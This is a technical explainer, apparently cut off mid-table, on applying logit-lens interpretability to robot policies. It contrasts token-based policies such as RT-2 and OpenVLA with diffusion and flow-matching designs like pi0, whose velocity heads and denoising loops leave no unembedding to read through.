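# Why diffusion and flow-matching robot policies have no unembedding to read through

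## The logit lens and what it needs from a model

A robot policy is a model that takes in a robot's observations, usually camera images and a written instruction, and outputs the robot's next motion. Many recent policies began as vision-language models, which are language models that also take in images, and were then trained further on recorded robot demonstrations.

Because of this ancestry, a tool for language models might also help show what goes on inside such a policy. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use a method called the logit lens that takes little compute. It turns the internal state of a middle layer into a ranked list of words. Applied to a robot policy with the same kind of layers, it might produce a ranked list of unfinished actions.

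That hope is reasonable for some policies, but Diffusion Policy, π0 and similar designs pose a problem. They make an action by refining random noise over several steps, and they contain no matrix that turns an internal state into an action. The lack of such a matrix matters because of what the lens requires from an ordinary language model.

### From internal state to next word

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and keeps one long vector of numbers at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

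$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes. At any depth, the state equals the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. In the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the state is a vector with 1,600 entries that passes through 48 layers.

After the last layer, a normalisation step brings the vector to a standard size. The variant called RMSNorm divides it by the root mean square of its entries, while the older LayerNorm also subtracts their mean. Next comes the unembedding, $W_U$, a fixed matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry (50,257 of them in GPT-2). The dot product of a row with the normalised state gives that token's score, or logit. A softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each by the total, which yields probabilities that sum to one:

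$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L)\big)$$

A model normally applies the formula above only to $h_L$, the state of its last layer. In the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies the same formula to an intermediate state $h_\ell$. The multiplication is possible because all the states have the same length. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the last state equals $h_\ell$ plus all the later updates, and that the lens sets those updates to zero, so a reading at layer 20 is the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing.

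On GPT-2 the results often made sense. The earliest layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, the middle layers gave plausible words, and the later layers approached the final prediction. In one example, the model read part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. After the words "model with 175", some intermediate layers favoured "million", but the final prediction was a comma, and the true next word was "billion". The convergence was not always gradual. When a sentence repeated an earlier phrase containing "plasma", the model predicted that word correctly only in the very last layers.

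### A reading worked by hand

Take a model whose residual stream holds two numbers and whose vocabulary holds three tokens: "cup", "plate" and "spoon". Their rows in the unembedding are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1). The model has two layers and uses plain RMSNorm. (LayerNorm would ruin so small an example, because subtracting the mean from two numbers leaves nothing but a multiple of (1, −1).)

After layer 1 the state is (7, 1). Its root mean square is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$, so the normalised state is (1.4, 0.2). Its dot products with the three rows are 2.8, 0.4 and −1.6, and the softmax turns these into 91%, 8% and 1%. Layer 2 adds (−9, 13), so the final state is (−2, 14). The same steps give 94% for "plate".

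| State | Vector | After RMSNorm | Logits (cup, plate, spoon) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 2.8, 0.4, −1.6 | 91%, 8%, 1% |
| Layer 2 (final) | (−2, 14) | (−0.2, 1.4) | −0.4, 2.8, −1.2 | 4%, 94%, 2% |
| Layer 1, rotated | (−1, 7) | (−0.2, 1.4) | −0.4, 2.8, −1.2 | 4%, 94%, 2% |

In this reading, "cup" is more likely halfway through the model and "plate" is more likely at the end. The bottom row shows how the reading can go wrong. If layer 1 had stored its result rotated by a quarter turn, as (−1, 7), and layer 2 had learned to work with the rotated state and add a further (−1, 7), the final state would still be (−2, 14) and the model's output would be the same. But the lens would now show 94% "plate" at layer 1, even though the state there carries the same information as before.

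### When the layers drift apart

nostalgebraist saw this problem from the start: a model could rotate its vector at every layer, lose nothing, and make the lens useless. The post offers two reasons why GPT-2 does not. Each layer adds to its input, so leaving the vector as it stands is easy to learn. And weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason is a guarantee. A rotation of the whole stream at once would do no harm, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one can turn every matrix that touches the stream along with it and the model behaves as before. $W_U$ would turn too. The lens fails only when an earlier layer turns relative to the last.

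Something like this happens in some models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of the language models BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. They also averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the model's average final output. At most layers of GPT-Neo, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. By the same measure, a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits.

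Their remedy, the tuned lens, gives every layer its own learned correction before the usual readout:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can rotate or stretch the state, and the vector $b_\ell$ can shift it. Training keeps the language model frozen and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final distribution. Because the target is that distribution rather than the true next word, training doesn't push the correction to learn things about language that the model lacks. The tuned lens gave better and much less biased predictions than the raw lens across the models tested.

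*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) relays the objection that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer when a prompt calls for an unspoken intermediate step. The training target explains this. In the toy model, training would reward a tuned lens for showing "plate" at layer 1, because the model ends up there, and the lens would hide the detour through "cup". A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, avoids this target. It estimates how a small change in the state at layer $\ell$ would move the final state, and uses that estimate in place of the skipped layers. *U-Space* (2026) uses a version averaged over many texts, so each layer again gets one fixed matrix. The logit lens is the special case in which that matrix is the identity.

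How much the correction matters seems to depend on the model and the question. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the raw lens with tuned lenses and saw no significant effect on its results, though this check used a single random seed and the paper calls it exploratory. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) keeps the raw lens but relies on it only in the last ten layers. Calibration also doesn't show that what the lens reads has a causal effect on the model's output. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

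### Four conditions

All of these lenses end by applying $W_U$. They require a model to meet four conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

The final map has to be fixed and close to linear. $W_U$ is the same matrix for every prompt and position, so a reading means the same thing on any text. The normalisation before it is not strictly linear, but Elhage and colleagues treat it as linear up to a variable scale. That scale does not affect the reading here. In the toy model, (7, 1) and (70, 10) give identical readings. Near-linearity also lets us split a logit into a sum of contributions, one from each layer, once the scale is known.

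The earlier layers must share a basis with the last one, so that a given direction in the vector represents roughly the same thing at both depths. BLOOM and GPT-Neo don't fully meet this condition, but it is the easiest one to work around because a learned affine map can often correct the mismatch.

The logit lens needs each output direction to have a name. Row 4,000 of the unembedding, for example, corresponds to a particular string of characters. The tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) assigned that string before training began, so we can look up what the row stands for without interpreting it.

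Finally, a single forward pass must determine the output distribution. This holds for a chatbot even though it can answer the same question differently each time, because the model samples a token only after the softmax has produced the probabilities. If the same prompt is run twice, the states at every layer are the same apart from numerical noise, whichever token is sampled. That token then joins the input for the next pass, which has its own states and distribution. So the lens always has a definite target, the output distribution of the pass it is applied to.

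### Robot policies that speak in tokens

Robot policies can meet all four conditions if their actions are tokens. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) did this in *RT-2*. They divided each continuous dimension of the robot's motion into 256 bins and wrote an action as a string of bin numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127". One of their two base models already had a token for every integer up to 1,000, and in the other they overwrote the 256 least used vocabulary entries. They added no action-only layers. When the prompt asks for an action, the system samples only from the valid action tokens, and a lens can apply the same restriction.

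*OpenVLA* (2024) follows the recipe with an open 7-billion-parameter model built on the language model Llama 2. It divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of each action dimension in the training data into 256 bins, which replace the last 256 entries of Llama's vocabulary. The model emits seven tokens per control step, for translation, rotation and the gripper. A lens reading would therefore have units. If the range for sideways movement were −2 to 2 cm, each bin would be about 0.16 mm wide, and a reading that ranked bin 200 highest at a middle layer would correspond to a movement of about 1.1 cm. The whole action takes seven passes, but each pass fully determines the distribution for its token.

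π0-FAST, from the company Physical Intelligence, stretches the idea of a name somewhat. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, found that simple binning breaks down at high control rates, where one second of two-armed shirt folding takes 700 tokens and each is nearly a copy of an earlier one. They compress the action chunk, the block of consecutive future actions that the policy generates at once. A discrete cosine transform rewrites each dimension's path as a sum of waves, rounding discards the faint ones, and byte-pair encoding, a method borrowed from text, merges common combinations into single tokens. The shirt-folding chunk shrinks to 53 tokens on average. *SCALE* (2026) gives π0-FAST's action vocabulary as 2,048 entries. Each entry still has a definite meaning, but that meaning is a pattern of wave coefficients, possibly spread over several joints, and one has to decode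 the whole sequence to see the motion.

So these three policies all have a fixed unembedding, a vocabulary of actions and one pass per distribution, which also lets researchers project such policies' internal weights onto tokens. It is less certain that the layers share a basis. There is no obvious reason for fine-tuning on robot data to make their bases diverge, but it might, so anyone using the lens on a new policy would have to check, as with a new language model.

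A model needs more than a vocabulary for the lens to show which action the robot will perform. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) starts from OpenVLA and keeps a 256-way output with a name for every bin, but it predicts all the tokens of a chunk in parallel, then masks the uncertain ones and predicts them again. A lens reading in an early round can match that round's output perfectly and still correspond to an action the robot never performs, because a later round replaced it.

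The original π0 also doesn't use a vocabulary for its actions. Pertsch and colleagues describe it as producing a one-second action chunk in 10 denoising steps, through a separate "action expert" of 300 million parameters. Which of the four conditions fail when actions come from denoising?

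## Finding the last layer: what Diffusion Policy, π0 and GR00T output

The unembedding in a language model is easy to find because it is the last matrix before the softmax. Denoising policies also have a last matrix, which in π0 is a plain linear layer. Whether it can serve as an unembedding depends on what it outputs, which the training target determines.

### Diffusion Policy predicts noise

Diffusion Policy, which Cheng Chi and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from demonstrations. Each one pairs an observation $o$ with the action chunk $a$ that the demonstrator carried out. Training spoils the chunk on purpose, by drawing random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape and mixing the two:

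$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,a + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

The index $k$ gives the noise level. It runs against flow time: $k=0$ is the finished action and the highest level, $k=K$, is practically pure noise. A fixed schedule lowers $\bar\alpha_k$ from 1 to nearly 0 along the way. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy chunk, the level and the observation, and training minimises the squared error of its guess at the noise:

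$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_k, k, o)\big\rVert^2$$

To act, the policy starts from pure noise and works down through the levels. In the standard procedure, DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models), each step removes part of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise $z$:

$$x_{k-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}}\left(x_k - \frac{1-\alpha_k}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k,o)\right) + \sigma_k z$$

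Here $\alpha_k$ is the ratio $\bar\alpha_k/\bar\alpha_{k-1}$, and $\sigma_k$ sets the size of the fresh noise added at every step except the last. Each pass outputs an estimate of the noise in its own input, not an action. The action is what remains after the last subtraction.

Diffusion Policy has a convolutional and a transformer variant, and the difference matters for reading the middle layers. The convolutional variant is a U-Net that slides filters along the time axis of the action chunk. Its first half shortens and widens the representation, and its second half reverses this. The class definition in D-Robotics' *backup wip*, a mirror of the code, sets the widths to 256, 512 and 1,024 channels. With a 16-step chunk, the deepest state has 4 positions of 1,024 numbers each, and the last state has 16 positions of 256. A convolution with kernel size one, which applies the same linear layer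 at every time step, then turns the 256 channels into one noise value per action coordinate. That layer has the wrong shape for most of the network, since it can't multiply a vector of 1,024 numbers. Even where the sizes match, no residual stream runs from end to end.

An image encoder compresses the observation's camera images into a vector. This vector and an embedding of $k$ shift (and optionally rescale) the channels in every block of the U-Net. In D-Robotics' copy, this is called global conditioning and is on by default.

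The transformer variant is closer to a language model. It has one token per action in the chunk and a residual stream of constant width. The action tokens take in the observation through cross-attention, which lets them draw on a separate set of observation tokens. A final normalisation and a linear layer give the noise estimate, so applying both to an earlier layer's output would give an early noise estimate.

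### π0 predicts a velocity

π0 uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion with simpler arithmetic. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, mix action and noise along a straight line:

$$x_\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

At flow time $\tau=0$ the chunk is pure noise and at $\tau=1$ it is the demonstrated action. The rate of change along the line is $a-\epsilon$, the same at every point, and this is the network's target:

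$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(x_\tau,\tau,o) - (a-\epsilon)\big\rVert^2$$

The paper prints the target as $\epsilon - a$, which must be a sign error, because its own sampling rule would then move the chunk away from the action. The quantity $a-\epsilon$ is usually called the velocity, meaning the rate at which the numbers in the noisy chunk should change as $\tau$ goes from 0 to 1, not the speed of the arm.

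Sampling follows the velocity with Euler's method, which treats it as constant over a short interval:

$$x_{\tau+\delta} = x_\tau + \delta\, v_\theta(x_\tau,\tau,o)$$

π0 takes ten steps with $\delta = 0.1$. If one joint's demonstrated value is 0.6 and the noise drawn for it is −1.4, the velocity is 2.0, each step adds 0.2, and the tenth step arrives at 0.6. Unlike DDPM, this loop adds no noise along the way. The same observation and the same starting noise give the same chunk.

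During sampling, of course, the network receives neither $a$ nor $\epsilon$. A squared-error loss rewards the average, so at each point the best output is the mean of $a-\epsilon$ over all the pairs that could have produced the current $x_\tau$. Some algebra turns this into

$$v^*(x_\tau,\tau,o) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a \mid x_\tau, o] - x_\tau}{1-\tau}$$

Take a robot that has to get round an obstacle, and suppose that half the demonstrators passed on the left ($a=-1$) and half on the right ($a=1$). For this case the expected action is $\tanh\big(x_\tau\tau/(1-\tau)^2\big)$, so the ideal ten-step run can be worked out by hand. Starting from a noise value of 0.5, it goes like this (every second step shown):

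| Flow time | Noisy action | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | −0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | (finished) |

The robot passes on the right, but the first four velocities point left. At $\tau=0$ the input is pure noise and contains no information about which side to pass on, so the average action is 0 and the velocity points from 0.5 towards 0. Starting at 0.5 gives the right side a small advantage, but this only turns the velocity to the right in later steps. The velocity at step two would be read accurately and still have the wrong sign as a guess at the action.

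π0's training samples low flow times $\tau$, where the actions are noisiest, more often than high ones. Black and colleagues argue that these times are the hard part for robots, because an observation narrows down the right action far more than a caption narrows down an image, so even the mean action is hard to predict. Under their formula, a flow time near 0.9 is sampled about a third as often as one near 0.

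### One inference call, with shapes

Physical Intelligence publishes code for π0 as openpi, and Hugging Face hosts a copy of an early version. The default settings specify the sizes at every stage of a call.

π0's backbone is PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google with about 3 billion parameters, 18 layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide. Three camera images become 256 tokens each, and the instruction takes up to 48 more. The backbone processes the resulting 816 positions once.

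The model caches only the keys and values from this pass. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's current state. For each token, it then takes a weighted sum of other tokens' values, with more weight on those whose keys match the token's query. An attention mask stops the image and text tokens from attending to anything that comes after them, so their keys and values can't depend on the noisy action and can be reused for all ten steps.

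The action expert then runs ten times. It also has 18 layers, but its stream is only 1,024 wide. At each step the code does the following.

1. It takes the current noisy chunk, 50 actions of 32 numbers each, and turns every action into one token of width 1,024. A further token holds the robot's own state, such as its joint angles.
2. The 51 tokens go through the 18 layers. As Hugging Face's *π0 and π0-FAST* (2025) explains, the action tokens can attend to every image, text and state token, and to each other in both directions.
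3. After a final normalisation, the code drops the state token and applies a linear layer from 1,024 to 32 to each of the 50 action tokens. This layer, `action_out_proj`, is the velocity head.
4. It multiplies the resulting 50 by 32 velocity by the step size and adds it to the chunk.

| Quantity | Shape | Computed |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone states, per layer | 816 × 2,048 | once |
| Cached keys, per layer | 816 × 256 | once |
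| Cached values, per layer | 816 × 256 | once |
| Noisy chunk | 50 × 32 | every step |
| Action-expert states, per layer | 51 × 1,024 | every step |
| Velocity | 50 × 32 | every step |

Two details can mislead anyone who records these tensors. First, the code runs time backwards, from 1 for noise to 0 for the action. Its target is noise minus action and its step is −0.1, so the signs cancel and the robot moves correctly, but a recorded output of `action_out_proj` is the negative of the velocity defined above. Second, the openpi copy recomputes the state token at every step, although the token's place in the mask would allow the code to cache it, as Black and colleagues note. This token can't attend to the noisy actions and receives no flow time, so its ten sets of states should be identical, and their lack of change during denoising is not a finding about the model.

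After the tenth step, the software cuts the 32 numbers down to the ones the robot uses and converts them to physical units. Black and colleagues ran most of their robots at 50 actions per second and computed a new chunk after every 25 actions, so these robots never carried out the second half of a typical chunk.

On a consumer graphics card, π0's backbone pass took 32 of the total 73 milliseconds, and its ten expert passes took 27 altogether. The expert's share can be larger. *MambaAct* (Pham, Nguyen Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten-step denoising took 70.1% of the latency in π0.5, the successor to π0. In both models, each chunk produces one set of backbone states and ten sets of expert states.

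### The backbone's last state goes nowhere

A language model's unembedding reads the state after the last layer. It would be natural to assume that the action expert also picks up from there, with the backbone first understanding the scene and then handing over a finished summary. The wiring is different. Izzo, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Early Exits for Task-Dependent Compute Allocation in Flow-Matching VLAs*, write it out for π0.5 and for SmolVLA, a smaller policy of the same type. With $P_{i-1}$ for the backbone state that enters layer $i$, the keys and values for that layer are

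$$K_i = W^K_i\,\mathrm{norm}_i(P_{i-1}), \qquad V_i = W^V_i\,\mathrm{norm}_i(P_{i-1})$$

Layer $i$ of the expert attends to the backbone's keys $K_i$ and values $V_i$, with the keys rotated to encode each token's position. So the expert's first layer reads the embeddings of the image patches and words before the backbone has combined them. Its last layer, the 18th, reads the output of backbone layer 17.

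The code in the Hugging Face copy of π0 applies a final normalisation to the output of backbone layer 18 and returns the result, but the sampling function discards it and keeps only the cache. So nothing that produces the action uses the one state that the unembedding was made for. Applying the logit lens at the end of the backbone therefore gives words from a vector that doesn't affect the robot's motion.

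During training, the action loss can change a weight only if that weight influences the velocity. In backbone layer 18, the key and value projections and the normalisation before them influence it. The query projection, the feed-forward block and the final normalisation don't, so they get no learning signal when π0 trains on actions alone. Earlier layers do get one, and their outputs can drift away from the form that the last layer was trained to use.

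The connection between the two parts is also narrow. PaliGemma's language model has a single key-value head, so all eight query heads share one key and one value per token, each with 256 numbers. (The paper lists 18 heads, but the code has eight.) At each layer, the expert therefore receives at most 512 linear combinations of each token's 2,048-number state. The other directions can still matter indirectly, because later backbone layers may move their content into directions that reach the expert.

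The rule holds less strictly in newer models. OpenTau (2026), an independent reimplementation of Physical Intelligence's π0.6, can have the backbone write a short text response before the robot acts. The language head uses the final backbone state to choose each word, the word re-enters the backbone as a new token, and the action expert attends to that token's keys and values. The final state therefore influences the action, but only through the words chosen from it. With the text response switched off, the code discards the final state, as π0's does.

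Black and colleagues also trained a smaller comparison model, π0-small, whose action expert cross-attends to the final-layer outputs of an observation encoder. π0-small has no pretrained language backbone, so there is no inherited unembedding to apply to those outputs.

### When flow time changes the readout

The network needs the noise level of its input, and how it receives that level determines whether the velocity head is a fixed map.

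In π0 the flow time enters at the bottom. For each noisy action $x$, the token that goes into the expert is

$$W_3\,\mathrm{swish}\big(W_2\,[\,W_1 x;\ \phi(\tau)\,]\big)$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is a vector of sines and cosines that encodes the flow time, the brackets join two vectors end to end, and swish is a smooth nonlinear function. After that the expert works like an ordinary transformer. Its final normalisation and velocity head are the same at every step, so a given final state always yields the same velocity.

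π0.5 moves the flow time into the normalisation layers. A small network turns $\tau$ into a conditioning vector, and each normalisation computes a scale $s$ and a shift $b$ from it. mstar, a software library with documentation on a Stanford site, and OpenTau both implement the operation the same way:

$$\mathrm{AdaNorm}(h,\tau) = \mathrm{norm}(h)\odot\big(1+s(\tau)\big) + b(\tau)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Inside the layers, the same conditioning vector also produces a gate that strengthens or weakens what each block adds to the residual stream. The last normalisation before the velocity head is adaptive as well. With $W$ and $c$ for the head's weights and bias, the velocity is

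$$v = W\,\mathrm{diag}\big(1+s(\tau)\big)\,\mathrm{norm}(h) + W\,b(\tau) + c$$

So the effective readout matrix is $W\,\mathrm{diag}(1+s(\tau))$, where $W$ is the stored matrix, and it differs at each of the ten steps. Suppose a row of $W$ is (1, 1) and the normalised state is (1.4, 0.2). With scales of zero, the output is 1.4 + 0.2 = 1.6. With scales of −0.5 and 2, the same state gives 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3.

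The scales depend on $\tau$ alone, and a ten-step sampler visits the same ten values every time, so one can compute the ten effective matrices in advance. But one can't expect to get the model's velocity by applying $W$ from the weights file with an ordinary normalisation. It is also unsafe to compare readings between steps without checking how much of a change comes from the scales.

π0.5 also drops the separate state token. *pi0 / pi0.5 代码阅读笔记*, a set of Chinese-language notes on the openpi code, points out that the layer which embedded it is gone. The robot's state arrives as text instead: according to OpenTau's code, each state value falls into one of 256 bins, and the bin numbers go into the prompt. A search for joint angles would start in the action expert in π0 and in the backbone in π0.5.

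The later models seem to differ from the earlier ones more in size than in design, though the evidence comes from OpenTau's reimplementations, not Physical Intelligence's own code. OpenTau's π0.6 has a 34-layer, 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 backbone and an expert of about 860 million parameters. It uses only five denoising steps, keeps the adaptive normalisation and ends in a linear velocity head. In OpenTau's π0.7, the expert again attends to a Gemma 3 backbone at every layer.

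Two changes in the π0.6 code matter for reading it. First, the initial actions of a chunk can stay frozen while the robot carries them out. Their tokens get the flow time of a finished action while the rest are still noisy, so the effective readout can differ between tokens within a single pass. Second, the backbone also learns to predict FAST-style compressed action tokens through a separate output head. The continuous expert never attends to these tokens, and the sampling loop doesn't produce them, but the trained head gives the backbone a vocabulary for motion that the original π0 lacked.

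### GR00T's separate action module

NVIDIA's GR00T models, built for humanoid and other robots, also predict a velocity by flow matching. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compare how GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 take in observations. N1.7's backbone, Cosmos-Reason2-2B, turns images and text into embeddings. A separate 32-layer transformer, which alternates between cross-attention and self-attention, then refines the action. The cross-attention layers draw on the embeddings, and a mask lets them attend to the text tokens only at every fourth layer by default.

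In π0, each expert layer reads from the backbone layer at the same depth. GR00T's action module uses one set of embeddings throughout, so it matters which backbone layer supplies them. GR00T N1, the first model in the series, took them from a middle layer because this was faster and worked better than using the last one. In versions that do this, the unembedding is off the path to the action, as it is in π0. The remaining language layers are off the path too, simply because they and the unembedding come after the layer that supplies the embeddings.

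GR00T N1 gave each type of robot its own small decoder network and used a label for the robot to select one. If a later version keeps this arrangement, its last layer isn't a single map. The same final state would give different velocities for a humanoid and a single arm, so a reading has to specify the robot. If the decoder contains a nonlinearity, the velocity also can't be split into a sum of contributions from each layer, the way logits can.

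### A head with 32 rows

π0's velocity head is linear and fixed, so it comes closest to an unembedding among these output maps. It is also tiny by comparison. PaliGemma's vocabulary has 257,152 entries, and its unembedding, which doubles as the table of input embeddings, has one row of 2,048 numbers for each. That is about 527 million numbers, more than the 300 million of the whole action expert. The velocity head has 32 rows of 1,024, or 32,768 numbers, plus 32 biases.

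The head's matrix has 32 rows, so its rank is at most 32. A token's normalised final state has 1,024 dimensions, so there is a subspace of at least 992 dimensions in which changes to the state have no effect on the token's velocity. An unembedding with far more rows than the state has entries may have no such subspace. In π0.5 the subspace changes with flow time, because the scales change the directions of the rows. The rows of the ten effective matrices can together span up to 320 dimensions, although those used at any one step span at most 32.

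Many robots use fewer than 32 action dimensions. SGLang, a software package for running models, lists a π0.5 checkpoint for the LIBERO simulation benchmark with seven output dimensions. The other 25 are padding, because openpi uses 32 numbers per action by default and fills shorter actions with zeros. The openpi loss includes the padded entries. Because these action entries are zero, their target velocity is $-\epsilon$, which the network can compute from its noisy input and the flow time without using the scene. The overall magnitude of a recorded velocity includes all 32 entries, most of which may reflect noise removal in coordinates that no motor uses.

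The final state can still be useful. Each of the 50 tokens passes through the head separately, so a chunk has 1,600 velocity values. In earlier layers, directions that the head ignores can hold task information that later layers turn into motion, which limits what one can learn by applying the velocity head to those layers.

Each of the 32 output coordinates can be labelled with a physical quantity, such as a joint angle or the gripper opening, rather than a word. The label depends on the robot, so the seventh coordinate might be the gripper on a six-joint arm but a joint on a seven-joint arm. Training also rescales the actions, so the outputs have to be converted back to physical units. If the software recovers a physical value as $m + s\,a$, then a velocity converts as $s\,v$, without the offset $m$. The result is in radians or centimetres per unit of flow time. Working out where the joint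 will end up also requires the current noisy chunk and the remaining steps.

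## Why no fixed linear map leads from an internal state to an action

π0's velocity head is linear and fixed, as an unembedding is, but it outputs only one of the ten increments that make up an action. How much this rules out depends on which internal state one starts from, and on how far the starting noise changes the finished action.

### The action as noise plus ten velocities

Number the denoising steps from 0 to 9, and write $x_i$ for the noisy chunk at the start of step $i$. With a step size of $\delta = 0.1$, the Euler updates add up to

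$$a = \epsilon + \delta\sum_{i=0}^{9} v_\theta(x_i,\tau_i,o)$$

This looks like a plain sum, but the network computes each velocity from a chunk that already contains the earlier ones. After two steps the chunk is

$$x_2 = \epsilon + \delta\,v_\theta(\epsilon,0,o) + \delta\,v_\theta\big(\epsilon+\delta\,v_\theta(\epsilon,0,o),\;\delta,\;o\big)$$

The noise goes through the action expert's 18 layers ten times, which is 180 layers in a row.

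The observation enters through the backbone's cached keys and values, which stay the same at every step. The noise and the flow time enter through the action tokens, and softmax attention brings the two sides together. From the backbone's tokens, an action token with query $q$ receives

$$\sum_j w_j V_j, \qquad w_j \propto \exp\big(q\cdot K_j/\sqrt{d}\big)$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. For fixed weights $w_j$, this expression is linear in the values $V_j$. But $q$ comes from the noisy action, so different noise gives different weights. Suppose that two image patches have the values −1 and +1. For one noisy action their scores are −2 and 2, and for another they are 2 and −2. The softmax gives weights of 2% and 98% in one case and the reverse in the other, so the action token receives +0.96 or −0.96 from the same backbone states.

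Language models also have attention and nonlinear layers, so these don't fully explain why π0 has no fixed linear map from an internal state to an action. No exact linear map leads from a language model's layer 20 to its logits either, and the logit lens works there only by skipping the layers in between. But at the end of the network, a language model needs only one matrix and a softmax to produce its complete output distribution, whereas π0 produces an increment, adds it to an action chunk that started as noise, and runs the action expert again.

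Diffusion Policy's standard sampler adds fresh noise at every step but the last, so the observation and starting noise don't fully determine the action. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto et al., 2025) uses a variant called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), which adds no noise after the start. This makes the action a deterministic function of the observation and starting noise, as in flow matching. A sampler can also use information from outside the network. *VLS* (Liu, Singh et al., 2026) adds the gradient of a reward function to the velocity during denoising, so a frozen policy can produce a different action from the same observation and noise.

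### Which maps exist

"No unembedding" can mean several things, and they aren't equally true.

No function, linear or otherwise, maps the backbone's states alone to the action. π0 computes those states once per observation, and they don't depend on the noise. *World-Calibrated Proposal-to-Action Flow for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes the same point about its own policy, whose backbone never attends to the action tokens. If two noise samples lead to different actions from the same observation, the backbone states are identical in both cases, and a function can't return two values for one input.

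That argument holds at every backbone layer, but it assumes that the noise changes the action, which one has to check for each policy. It also doesn't rule out a map to the distribution of actions. For a given robot state, the cached keys and values fully determine that distribution, much as a language model's last state determines a distribution over tokens. But π0 has no matrix that converts the keys and values into this distribution, so one has to estimate it by running the expert on many noise samples.

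The action expert's states depend on the noise, and each denoising step produces a new set of them. *DiMaS* (2026), which presents a method for steering such policies, therefore indexes each expert state by denoising step as well as by layer. The model's weights contain no map from any one of these states to the finished action, because the head outputs only a velocity.

This claim is weaker than the one about the backbone, because it might still be possible to train a linear map that the model lacks. Near the end of denoising, most of the action is already in the chunk, and the expert's tokens start out as embeddings of that chunk, so a linear map fitted to late states might recover the finished action quite well. At step 0, the same map would have to approximate all the remaining computation.

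A linear map does take the last normalised expert state to that step's velocity. Its matrix is the same at every step in π0, but in π0.5 it changes with the flow time in a way that can be computed beforehand. Other policies of this type have the same arrangement. In *A²-VLA* (2026), for example, the action head maps each action token's state to a 14-dimensional velocity. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies π0.5's own last normalisation and head to expert states, treats the result as a velocity, then scales it and adds it to the noisy chunk before comparing anything in action coordinates.

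For π0 one can go a step further. Let $n_i$ be the normalised final state of one action token at step $i$, so that its velocity is $Wn_i + c$. Putting this into the sum gives

$$a = \epsilon + c + W\Big(\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=0}^{9} n_i\Big)$$

A fixed matrix therefore does lead to π0's action, but only from the average of ten states and after one adds the starting noise. Saying that π0 has "no unembedding" is too strong if taken literally, because π0 lacks one only for individual states.

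### Two equally good actions

The obstacle from the previous section, which half the demonstrators pass on the left ($a=-1$) and half on the right ($a=1$), shows what can go wrong with a single state. The ideal velocity there is

$$v^*(x,\tau) = \frac{\tanh\big(\tau x/(1-\tau)^2\big)-x}{1-\tau}$$

The tanh term is the expected action, which is the best available estimate of the finished action. It equals $x + (1-\tau)v$, where $v$ is the velocity. The table shows two ten-step runs with the same observation, one starting from a noise value of +0.5 and the other from −0.5.

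| Flow time | Estimate, from +0.5 | Velocity, from +0.5 | Estimate, from −0.5 | Velocity, from −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | −0.44 | −0.06 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | −0.35 | −0.13 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | −0.21 | −0.22 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.03 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.51 | −0.61 | −0.51 |
| 0.6 | 0.91 | 1.26 | −0.91 | −1.26 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.56 | −1.00 | −1.56 |
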